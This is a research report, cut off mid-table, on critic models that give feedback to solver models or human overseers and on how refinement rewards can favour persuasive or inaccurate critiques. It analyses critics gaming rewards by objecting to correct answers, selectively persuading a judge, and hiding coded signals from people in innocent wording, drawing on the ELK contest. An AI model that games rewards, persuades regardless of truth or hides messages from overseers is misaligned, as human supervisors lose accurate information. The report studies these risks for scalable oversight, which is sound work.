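# Critic models that change another model's answers and critic models that inform human overseers

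## What does a critic model do, and who reads its feedback?

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and a proposed answer and writes feedback on the answer, called a critique. The answer usually comes from another language model, the solver, which researchers also call the actor, the generator or the policy. A critique may contain a verdict on whether the answer is right, the reasons for it, the location of an error and advice on how to fix it. Formats vary between projects. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that attaches comments to quoted passages of an answer. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is asked to write an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a final judgement of correct or incorrect.

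In many training algorithms, "critic" also refers to a function that estimates how much reward a model can still expect from a half-finished text, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines it. The rest of this report does not discuss that kind of critic, because it outputs a number and writes no feedback.

### A wrong answer to an algebra problem

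Suppose a solver has to find x in the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. It writes 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 and concludes that x = 7. The slip is a common one at school: the solver multiplied the x in the bracket by 3 and left the 2 alone. The first line should read 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, which gives x = 11. A critic reads the problem and the solution and writes:

> The answer x = 7 is wrong. Substituting 7 into the original equation gives 15 on the left side and 19 on the right. The error is in the first line, where the 3 should multiply both terms in the bracket, making the left side 3x − 6. The solution needs to be redone from that line.

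The critique opens with a verdict, then gives the place of the error and the reason for it, and ends with a sentence of advice. The remark about 15 and 19 is a checkable claim, meaning one that a reader can test without trusting the critic, in this case by multiplying.

The correct answer, 11, is the ground truth, which a researcher can use to check both the solver's answer and the critic's verdict. In mathematics it comes from an answer key, and in programming it often comes from unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The critic's verdict accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth. Researchers need to calculate it separately for right and wrong answers. If eighty out of a hundred answers are right, a critic that approves all of them scores 80 per cent overall but catches none of the twenty errors.

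Developers can also use scores like these for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same input, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. What the model learns depends on what the reward measures. A developer could give the critic a reward of 1 for the verdict "wrong" on x = 7 and 0 for "right". Or the developer could ignore the verdict, give the critique to the solver, and give the critic a reward of 1 if the solver's second attempt is 11. This second kind of reward is a refinement reward. A critic that learns from it is an effect-trained critic, because its reward depends on what its text causes a reader to do. The truth of the text affects the reward only insofar as it changes what the reader does.

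### Three readers

The first possible reader is the solver itself. It takes in the problem, its first attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution. In the example, it expands the bracket correctly and gets 11. The new answer alone does not prove that the critique helped, since a solver can also improve by trying again. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a capable solver may improve while ignoring the feedback, and that sound feedback may fail because the solver cannot carry it out.

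A judge model is a language model that reads an answer, with or without a critique, and decides whether to accept it. It doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a mathematics question, a solution and a critique of the solution, and sampled its decision eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic received the remainder. If six of the eight votes accept x = 7, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25, apart from any penalties for length or format. The judge's votes can be wrong, because Kenton and colleagues deliberately chose a judge weaker than the solver would become, and a weak judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one because of the critique.

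The remaining reader is the human overseer, who has to decide whether to rely on the answer. The overseer may be a pupil about to copy x = 7 into an exercise book or an engineer about to merge a change to a program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that once a model is in use, people are frequently in this position, with one model's answer to accept or reject. The paper likens this to consultancy, an experimental protocol in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to questions from a less capable judge. In debate, the better-known alternative, two models argue for opposing answers. Adding a critic gives the overseer a second opinion, but that opinion may also be wrong.

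### What each reader needs

The critique of x = 7 is useful to all three readers, but it is a slightly misleading example because small changes would make it useful to one reader but not another.

If the critic had written only "Multiply out the bracket again and take care with both terms," the solver would probably get to 11, but the pupil couldn't tell whether 7 was wrong or the critic was only suggesting a check. The pupil could reject the answer after reading "Wrong: put 7 back and you get 15 on one side and 19 on the other." With that feedback by itself, though, the solver would still have to find its own mistake, and a weak one might well replace 7 with another wrong number.

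False critiques are more troubling. Suppose the critic writes that the solver made a sign error when it moved 2x across the equals sign and should start again from the original equation, but there was no sign error. A competent solver that starts again may still get 11, and a refinement reward would then give the critic full credit. The pupil who checks the step the critic named will find nothing wrong and may reasonably conclude that 7 is correct. Or suppose the solver had answered 11 in the first place and the critic called it wrong. A solver that reworks the problem and gets 11 again has lost only time, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if only the second answer is scored. But a person who trusts the critic's verdict will reject a correct answer.

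These invented cases show only that a critique can help a solver without accurately informing a person. Whether critics learn to write such critiques in training is an empirical question.

A solver needs feedback it can use to repair its answer, and which feedback it can use depends on the solver. Kim and colleagues tested this on writing tasks. They first held the draft and the revising model fixed and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. A separate model rated the larger critics' feedback higher on its own merits, but on average the revising model followed it hardly any more closely and improved its draft hardly any more. They then held the critique fixed and used a larger revising model, which followed the feedback better and gained more from it. All of these scores come from model judges, on tasks with no answer key, so they are weaker evidence than a count of correct solutions.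 Still, the comparison gives good reason to doubt that a critique's quality is the same for every reader.

Critiques that people write for a model to act on have to meet similar requirements. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a workflow in which human annotators comment on a model's draft video caption and the model uses the comments to produce the final version. The comments must be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they explain how to fix an error as well as what it is. The criteria don't include stating how confident the annotator is or how someone else could confirm the criticism, and a model that only carries out corrections needs neither.

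A person deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether it is wrong, since that settles the decision, and where, since few people have time to reread everything. They also need to know how confident the critic is in each criticism. If an editor has ten flagged paragraphs and time to check only three, ten equally emphatic complaints don't help them choose. Advice on how to fix the answer is useful but secondary, and someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer may not need it.

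Finally, the person needs a way to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) tries to explain the confusing results of experiments in which AI systems explained their recommendations to human decision makers, often without improving the decisions. It argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. Fluency and a full account of the system's reasoning are not enough by themselves. The theory concerns explanations in general, but it probably applies to critiques too, since a critique explains a verdict. The paper adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. A person can check in seconds whether 7 solves an equation, but there is no equally quick test for the claim that a long report has misread its sources.

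Some developers think the human-facing kind of critique is the one that needs correcting. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) complain that existing methods mostly train critics to evaluate answers without connecting the errors they find to improvements in the output, which they say limits the critiques' practical value. This is a fair complaint if the goal is a system that revises its own drafts, but evaluation is what a human overseer needs from a critic.

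### Scalable oversight and two lines of research

Interest in critics comes largely from tasks where an unaided person cannot tell good work from bad. The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human supervision in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use it for the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of human time, and the second adds a shortage of human ability, which hiring more reviewers does not fix.

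Bowman and colleagues use medical advice to illustrate the problem. A language model has learned from far more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a lot of outdated and debunked material. They ask whether people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Clinicians would grade the result at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. It lets them study oversight of a more knowledgeable system while experts still know the right answers.

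Bowman and colleagues list critics among the techniques for such a setting. Their use depends on a key assumption, stated in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

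Recent work on critic models follows two lines, one in which people read the critiques and one in which another model does. In the first, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques to help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for code using human ratings. The second began with *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), which rewarded a critic for the quality of the answers that GPT-3 wrote after reading its critiques. Xie and colleagues applied this approach to programming problems, and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for correct verdicts. Xi and colleagues present critic training as a method for scalable oversight. Xie and colleagues count it as evidence for scalable oversight that their critic could help GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it trained with. Yet the two teams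 define measures only for the correctness of the solver's revised answers and the accuracy of the critic's own judgements, and none for decisions made by people.

That leaves a gap between the motive and the evidence. Refinement training rewards a critic for changing what another model writes, but oversight requires that a person end up with a correct belief about an answer. Does this training produce critics that persuade, that is, move a reader towards a conclusion by means that would work whether or not it is true? If so, can those critics still help people supervise work they could not judge alone?

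## What does a reward based on another model's response pay for?

One round of refinement training begins with a task x and the solver's answer y. The critic reads both and writes a critique c. The solver then reads x, y and c and writes a revised answer y′. A program scores y′, for instance by comparing it with an answer key, and the training algorithm uses the score as the reward to update the critic. In the setup of Xi and colleagues, the solver does not change during training.

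The algorithm also subtracts a penalty, called the KL term, that grows as the critic's output drifts from that of the model it was trained from. The penalty helps keep training stable.

The scoring program takes y′ as its input, and in some versions y as well, but never c.

### Three formulas with the same ranking

Xi and colleagues compared three rewards of this kind. Let C(y) be 1 if an answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

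r_refine = C(y′)

r_delta = C(y′) − C(y)

r_correction = 1.0 if y was wrong and y′ is right, 0.2 if both are right, and 0 if y′ is wrong

| What happens to the answer | r_refine | r_delta | r_correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right, and stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, and stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

r_delta ranks the critiques of a given answer exactly as r_refine does, although it seems fairer because it gives the critic no credit for an answer that was already right. The rankings match because r_delta subtracts C(y), which is the same for every critique of the same answer. Suppose the solver's revision is right 60 per cent of the time after critique A and 40 per cent after critique B. Under r_refine they earn 0.6 and 0.4 on average. Under r_delta they earn the same amounts if the original answer was wrong, and −0.4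 and −0.6 if it was right. Critique A leads by 0.2 in every case. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the critique also leaves the average update to the critic unchanged, although it can make individual updates more or less noisy.

The same is true of r_correction, though this is less obvious from its formula. It equals r_refine for a wrong answer and 0.2 times r_refine for a right one, so it ranks critiques of the same answer in the same order. But spoiling a right answer now lowers the critic's reward by only 0.2, while failing to repair a wrong one still lowers it by 1. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does better by urging changes, and Xi and colleagues did observe more aggressive advice under this reward.

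Their own method adds a reward, r_dis, that does depend on the critique's text. It equals 1 if the critic's verdict on y matches C(y) and 0 otherwise. In the final stage of training, the critic receives r_refine plus a weighted r_dis. But r_dis depends only on the verdict, so it is still 1 if the critic correctly calls an answer wrong and gives an invented reason.

### How three projects scored the revision

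The early version of this method used a reward that was much less closely tied to truth. In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size that they left unchanged. The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques and was then trained with reinforcement learning. For summaries and plans of everyday activities, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The method improved text-similarity scores by up to 10 per cent in relative terms.

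Akyürek and colleagues chose ROUGE because it is quick to compute, but it is a poor test of accuracy. In one of their examples, a summary describes Bill, who betrays the main character, as that character's father instead of his friend. Correcting this changes one word, so a critique that left the mistake alone and brought the rest of the phrasing closer to the reference could receive a higher reward.

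Programming allows a stricter check. Xie and colleagues ran each revised program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and gave the critic a reward of 1 if the program passed all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. They call this a proxy task because it replaces a hard measurement, how helpful a critique is, with an easy count of working programs. They used 18,820 problems from programming competitions, and both the critic and the solver started out as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model.

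For each program, the critic writes a group of critiques and the solver makes one revision for each. A critique's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four critiques of a failing program lead to revisions that pass. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful critiques score +1 and the others −1. The two successful critiques get the same score even if one found the real bug and the other described a bug that does not exist. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, every score is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

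On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the solver passed 7.88 per cent of problems at the first attempt. It passed 8.36 per cent with critiques from the critic model before training, and 11.76 per cent after one critique from the trained critic. The trained critic clearly helped, and passing tests is much better evidence of help than overlap in wording. These figures do not measure whether the critiques described the programs correctly.

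Yu and colleagues wanted a reward that would also work for dialogue and summaries, where there are no tests to run, so they replaced the answer key with a judge model's preferences. Their reward, critique utility, is the probability that an answer revised in response to the critique is better than the original. To estimate it, they had the solver write five revisions for each critique. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct then compared each revision with the original once in each order, scoring 1 if the revision won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. The reward was the average of the ten scores.

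GPT-4 made the comparisons in the tests. Critiques by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, had an average utility of 70.8 per cent before training and 81.1 per cent after it. Yu and colleagues also trained a version for which the judge compared the critiques instead of the revisions, and it reached only 72.3 per cent. Scoring the revisions therefore works better when the aim is to improve them.

But solvers that revised their answers without a critic scored 72.6, more than with the untrained critic, so a critic could contribute nothing and still get most of the score. This matters less in training, where the method compares several critiques of the same answer, but a high utility score is still weak evidence of a good critique. Yu and colleagues also found that their trained critics led to more accurate answers on ten benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming, so the critics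 weren't only making answers more attractive to a judge.

### Where truth enters the reward

All of these rewards depend on a reader's response. What separates them is whether anyone compares that response with the truth.

Xie and colleagues based the critic's reward on a program's check of the revised answer. We call this a checked-revision reward. If the reader is a judge model that accepts or rejects an answer, a developer can instead reward the critic when the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. This is a correct-verdict reward. The developer can also reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the verdict the critic argued for, whether or not that verdict is right. This is an agreement reward, and it is easier to use because it needs no answer key.

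A critic might tell its reader that 11 is wrong for the equation in the previous section, whose solution is x = 11. An agreement reward gives the critic 1 if the judge believes it. A correct-verdict reward gives the critic 0 if the judge believes it and 1 if the judge ignores it. A checked-revision reward depends on whether the solver arrives at 11 again after reading the criticism. Only the agreement reward encourages the critic to convince its reader regardless of the truth. The Google DeepMind experiment described earlier used this kind of reward for its critic.

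Critique utility does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The judge, Qwen, compares two answers, but no one checks the revised answer against a key, and the critic doesn't argue for a verdict. The critic is rewarded for revisions that look better to Qwen. If Qwen tends to mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, a critic can score well by telling the solver to sound more confident.

### What counts as persuasion

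Persuasion, as defined earlier, works whether or not the conclusion is true. One way to test a critique for persuasion is to imagine that its conclusion is false and ask whether the critic could still make the same argument. Suppose a critic writes, "Put 7 back into the equation and you get 15 on one side and 19 on the other." This convinces a reader who does the sum only because 7 is wrong, since a correct answer would make the two sides equal. But a critic could write "Any experienced teacher would recognise this as a beginner's mistake" just as easily about a correct solution, so it is persuasion even when the solution is wrong.

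The definition concerns the means the critic uses, so we don't have to decide whether a language model has intentions. It also excludes some inaccurate critiques. The invented sign error in the previous section only prompted the solver to try again, and the solver may never have accepted the claim about the sign. A refinement reward can therefore produce false text that doesn't persuade the solver, though it may still mislead a person.

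Economists use the word "persuasion" more broadly. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the reader knows how the information was produced and responds to it rationally. Showing someone a failing test case is also persuasion by that definition.

The economic model is still useful because it shows that a critic could win agreement without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the facts are, and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but has to report the result honestly. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, since innocence is more likely than guilt, and convicts the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation is complete.

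The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that guilt and innocence are equally likely and, by assumption, convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent. Thirty of the convictions and all 40 acquittals are correct, so the judge gets 70 decisions right. The judge would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

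A critic that earns an agreement reward when the judge rejects an answer could do something similar by choosing what to examine. It might report only features found in every bad answer but also in many good ones, such as a missing intermediate step. Each report would be true, and the judge would reject more answers without judging them more accurately. In the prosecutor example, conditions are unusually good for the reader. The prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result, and the judge knows how the investigation was set up, but someone reading a language model's critique has neither protection.

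### Does the argument against these rewards hold?

When a critic is rewarded only for how another model responds to its critique, some inaccurate critiques will produce the response that earns the reward. The worry is that training reinforces those critiques, so what the critic writes need not be an accurate assessment of the answer.

Under r_refine, r_delta, r_correction and critique utility, reward reaches the text only through the reader, as their formulas show. This isn't always true of the whole training process. One exception is the verdict reward in Xi and colleagues' method. In the work of Xie and colleagues, the critic began by imitating critiques that a model had written after seeing the unit test results, so it first learned to give verdicts from examples informed by whether the programs worked. The KL penalty then limits how far reinforcement learning can move the critic from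 that starting point. This gives some protection, but not in every case. For example, when a program had failed completely, the hints used to produce those critiques encouraged advice to start from scratch, which a solver can follow without anyone learning what was wrong.

Whether inaccurate critiques can earn the reward depends on the solver. If the solver would probably correct a wrong answer on a second attempt without help, the critic will be rewarded for almost any criticism of that answer. Akyürek and colleagues point to earlier work, by two separate teams, in which the largest models did better when simply asked to revise an answer than when they first read their own critiques of it. With a solver like that, the reward does little to encourage accuracy. It does more when the solver follows critiques closely, because the solver then follows bad advice too and fails the check. Xi and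 colleagues trained their solver to follow critiques faithfully. They did this so that it would act on the critiques it received, but the training should also make false critiques less likely to be rewarded.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training leads the critic to write inaccurate critiques. For that to happen, inaccurate critiques must earn at least as much reward as the accurate ones the same critic could have written, not just sometimes earn one. If naming the real bug leads to a working program 60 per cent of the time and naming an imaginary one does so 40 per cent of the time, training favours naming the real bug. If both succeed half the time, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, and what the critic learns will depend mostly on which kind it wrote more often at the start.

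Training favours inaccurate text only if that text gets a higher reward than accurate text. For example, a solver might tend to keep its first answer when it reads "I am not sure about the third line," but start over when it reads "This is completely wrong." A critic that is unsure would then get a higher reward by overstating its confidence. Experiments would have to test whether real solvers behave like this, and the results could differ from one solver to another.

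The argument shows that these rewards don't require accuracy, but not that they reduce accuracy. For that, we would need evidence that inaccurate critiques receive higher rewards than accurate ones in practice, or that accuracy falls during training for some other reason.

### What a checked answer can and cannot punish

A good objection to this argument is that when a program checks the revised answer, misleading text tends to produce wrong revisions, which get no reward. A critic that regularly misleads the solver should therefore lose reward and change. This is an advantage over an agreement reward, under which a successful deception receives as much reward as a sound criticism.

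But the penalty works only on average, and it can be small. Suppose that a solver gets 30 of 100 hard problems right. A critic calls every answer wrong and tells the solver to start again. The solver repairs 30 per cent of its 70 wrong answers, which is 21, and spoils 10 per cent of its 30 right ones, which is 3. It now has 48 right answers. If the critic had given the same advice on the wrong answers but left the right ones alone, the solver would have 51, so misjudging every right answer reduced the improvement only from 21 to 18.

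On easier problems the same habit backfires. If 80 of the 100 answers were right at the start, the solver would repair 6 and spoil 8, and end up with fewer right answers than it had before. How much a checked revision punishes false alarms therefore depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with, and that is a fact about the training problems and the solver. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any such mix.)

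Even on the hard problems, a critic gets slightly more reward on each right answer by calling it right, so the reward encourages a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones to do so. But the signal is weak. If the solver spoils one right answer in ten after a false alarm, and the algorithm looks at a single revision for each critique, nine false alarms in ten don't lower the reward. Xie and colleagues had trouble with this kind of noise, because the reward depends on both which critique and which revision are sampled. They compared groups of critiques to reduce it.

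The penalty for a false alarm also depends on which solver reads the critique. If the solver always recovers from false alarms, the critic isn't penalized for them, however much they would harm a person who couldn't redo the work. A stronger solver may recover more often, so replacing a weak solver with a strong one could remove part of the pressure to be accurate. The check is also possible only for tasks where someone already has the answer or a reliable test for it, while scalable oversight is mostly about tasks where no one does.

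### Useful to a model, opaque to a person

With a refinement reward, the critic and the solver are at least not opponents, because the critic earns its reward when the revision is right and the solver's own training usually favours right answers too. The standard economic model of this sort of communication is cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In the model, an informed sender sends a message that the receiver cannot verify and that does not itself affect either side's payoff. The more closely the two sides' interests agree, the more the message can convey, and if their interests are the same, the sender can pass on everything it knows.

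That is encouraging for refinement, but less so for a person who reads the same messages as the solver, because in the model any word can carry any meaning. Two parties who agree that "yes" means no can communicate perfectly well, but an outsider who takes their words literally will understand the opposite of what they mean, even if neither party has any reason to deceive the outsider.

AI safety researchers encountered much the same problem when trying to make a model report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is actually happening. People train the reporter on simple scenes that they fully understand. One reporter that would do well in this training translates the system's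 knowledge into words. Another answers with what a person watching the video would believe. As long as people judge the scenes correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and so score equally in training. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera so well that no one watching would notice.

Christiano and colleagues thought that studying this problem would also help show when it is unsafe to train part of a system purely by the final result. A refinement reward trains a critic this way.

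The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, then received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe one family of proposals that would reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. A second model uses the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the internal state of the system that makes the predictions, and the reporter gets a higher reward if the answers help. The hope was that an honest account of events would be an especially simple and useful form of information, so a reporter that only told people what they would believe anyway would get a lower reward. This is very close to a refinement reward, with the reporter in place of the critic and the second model in place of the solver.

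The objection is that the reporter could hide a code in its answers. It could vary its phrasing and grammar without changing the meaning, and the second model could learn to read the variations. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle, and use those answers as signals. Hiding information in innocent-looking text is called steganography. A critic might similarly come to use "check this carefully" for an error in the loop and "double-check this" for an error in the input. The solver would repair the right part of the program, but an engineer reading the critique couldn't tell from these phrases where the error was.

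Some entrants suggested countering this by removing variations in wording, limiting the reporter to questions with only a few possible answers, and penalising answers that are inconsistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center replied that many different accounts of the world may fit what the camera shows, and a reporter could encode information in its choice among them. That information could also include whether anyone had tampered with the camera. The Center regarded this as a further pessimistic assumption, since such a code might be too hard to compute, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this case could defeat.

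These thought experiments apply only partly to present critics. In the contest proposals, the second model learns to use the reporter's answers, so the two can develop a code together. In the experiments of Akyürek, Xie and Xi and their colleagues, the solver did not change while the critic was being trained, so the critic could exploit only associations the solver already had. An elaborate private language seems unlikely under those conditions, though the critic might still discover phrases that affect the solver in ways a person would not expect. The danger should be greater when developers train the critic and the solver together.

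A recent theorem suggests that better feedback will not remove the underlying difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model to answer questions about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. As Christiano and colleagues feared, honest answers and answers that the evaluator would judge to be true can be the same throughout training, so no reward for behaviour can separate them, and they may differ when circumstances change.

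A critic's verdict is an answer to a question, so the theorem should also bear on r_dis and correct-verdict rewards, even though both include the truth. But the theorem is about guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still work nearly all the time. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give a model an incentive to answer honestly.

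## Can a critic improve answers while misjudging them?

A critic can improve answers while misjudging them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. A solver has answered 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. It leaves an answer unchanged if the critic calls it right and tries again if the critic calls it wrong. When it tries again, it corrects 40 per cent of its wrong answers and keeps 98 per cent of its right ones.

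A solver starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If a critic calls every answer wrong, the solver keeps an average of 58.8 right answers and repairs 16 wrong ones, finishing with 74.8 right answers. A second critic correctly judges 90 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and wrongly flags 6, of which the solver keeps 5.88. It also flags 36 wrong answers, of which the solver repairs 14.4. With this critic, the solver finishes with about 74.3 right answers.

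The worse judge earns the higher reward under r_refine, which counts correct revisions. A person would learn nothing from its verdicts, since it gives the same one every time. The other critic's verdicts would be useful, since it is correct in 54 of the 58 cases where it calls an answer right and in 36 of the 42 where it calls one wrong.

The outcome changes if the solver gives way more easily. Suppose it keeps only 90 per cent of the right answers that the critic calls wrong:

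| Solver and reward | Critic that always objects | Critic that is 90 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 98 per cent, r_refine | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Keeps 90 per cent, r_refine | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Keeps 90 per cent, r_correction | 26.8 | 26.3 |

With the weaker solver, the accurate critic scores clearly higher under r_refine. But the critic that always objects still scores higher under r_correction, which gives only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right.

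### When the worse judge wins

Let p be the share of answers that are right at the start. Let f be the share of wrong answers the solver fixes when the critic objects, and s the share of right answers it spoils when the critic objects. A critic has verdict accuracy a_R on right answers and a_W on wrong ones. Its average r_refine per answer is

p[1 − (1 − a_R)s] + (1 − p) a_W f

A critic that always objects gets p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f. Subtracting one from the other shows that constant objection earns more when

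(1 − p) f (1 − a_W) > p s a_R

The left side is the number of repairs that the better judge loses by approving some wrong answers, and the right side is the number of right answers that its approval saves from being spoiled. In the first example these are 1.6 and 1.08 per hundred answers. If the solver spoils 10 per cent instead of 2, the right side rises to 5.4 and the better judge leaves more answers correct. Under r_correction the right side falls to a fifth of that, which is 1.08 again.

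If the critic catches every error, a_W is 1 and the left side is zero, so always objecting can never do better. The conflict arises only when the critic is sometimes unsure, as every critic is on hard tasks.

The same reasoning works for a single answer. Suppose the critic's best estimate is that the answer has a probability q of being right. Objecting brings an expected gain of (1 − q)f and an expected loss of qs, so the critic earns most by objecting whenever

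q < f / (f + s)

A person would normally want a critic to call an answer wrong when q is below one half. With the first solver the threshold is 95 per cent, so the critic does best by calling an answer wrong even when it is 90 per cent likely to be right. With the second solver the threshold is 80 per cent, and r_correction raises it back to 95 per cent. If the solver never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the critic does best by calling every answer wrong.

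A solver that resists bad criticism therefore removes the pressure on the critic to be accurate. A fragile solver can distort verdicts in the opposite direction. If it repairs 10 per cent of wrong answers (f) but spoils 30 per cent of right ones (s), the critic should reject an answer only when the chance that it is right is below 25 per cent, so it should approve some answers that are probably wrong. The verdict with the best expected result always matches the critic's best guess only if f and s are equal, which there is no reason to expect.

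In this simple model, the solver revises or stops depending on the verdict. A critic might avoid the conflict by writing "probably right, but check the third line", if the solver acts on advice that comes with a favourable verdict. Training also doesn't always find the highest-reward policy, especially when it beats the alternative by only half an answer in a hundred.

Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues ran a simulation that showed part of this trade-off. They gave a simulated solver a 10 per cent chance of being right on its first attempt, then varied how much the critic's feedback improved the next attempt and how well the system recognised right answers at the end. Strong feedback with weak recognition could beat stronger recognition with no useful feedback. One ability can therefore make up for the other when a developer wants more working programs, but this doesn't help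 a person who needs the critic's verdict.

### Cautious and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for this problem in real training runs, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques written by a related model, keeping only those that led to a correct revision. The critic had therefore learned from examples chosen for their effect on the answer even before reinforcement learning began.

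They then trained the critic separately with each of the three rewards described in the previous section. Under r_refine and r_delta, the solver spoiled fewer right answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. Xi and colleagues call these critics conservative because their feedback encouraged the solver to leave its answers alone. They call the critic trained with r_correction aggressive. It helped the solver repair more wrong answers but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers the solver spoiled.

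They also tracked the critics' accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. With each of the three rewards, accuracy rose for one group and fell for the other. In the plots, accuracy ranged from roughly 85 to 95 per cent on right answers and from about 55 to 70 per cent on wrong ones, so even at their best these critics missed about 30 per cent of the wrong answers.

The pattern fits the threshold calculation. The rewards r_refine and r_delta share a threshold and produced similar critics, while r_correction has a higher threshold and produced more objections. But Xi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest only that the rewards do not account for the critic's verdicts because they are calculated from the solver's answers.

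A rise in one group and a fall in the other could also mean that training moved the critic's threshold for judging an answer wrong but hardly changed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a doctor who starts sending more patients for tests will catch more illnesses and alarm more healthy people without becoming better or worse at diagnosis.

These results show poor judgment by the critics, not persuasion. Xi and colleagues did not examine whether the critics became more emphatic or invented more errors. The results also do not show deliberate deception, which would require evidence that a critic could tell an answer was right and called it wrong anyway. A small model that misses three or four errors in ten may be unable to tell.

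### Training the verdict first

The remedy of Xi and colleagues, which they call Critique-RL, splits training into two stages. In Stage I the critic judges each step of the solution and then the final answer. It earns only r_dis, the reward for a correct verdict, and the solver's revision plays no part. Training maximises the average of

r_dis − β KL(starting critic ‖ Stage I critic)

Here β sets the strength of the KL term. Stage II adds r_refine:

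r_refine + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL(Stage I critic ‖ Stage II critic)

The KL term now helps r_dis preserve the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, because it keeps the critic close to the model produced by Stage I rather than the earlier model trained only by imitation.

The protection r_dis gives depends on β₁. In the invented example, adding r_dis changes the threshold from f / (f + s) to (f + β₁) / (f + s + 2β₁). With the solver that keeps 98 per cent of its right answers, the threshold falls from 95 per cent to 73 when β₁ is 0.2, and to 59 when β₁ is 0.9. It moves towards 50 per cent, where the verdict would always match the critic's best guess, but does not reach it. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in their main description and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear how strong the correction was in their main experiments.

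They compared their critic with one trained only by imitation and two trained only on the outcome of revisions. One of the two used CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method, and the other used Retroformer, an older method another team developed for decision-making tasks. The table shows the percentage of right answers after revision and the percentage of correct verdicts for the 3B model. MATH contains harder mathematics problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

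| Critic | MATH answers | MATH verdicts | GSM8K answers | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA answers | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
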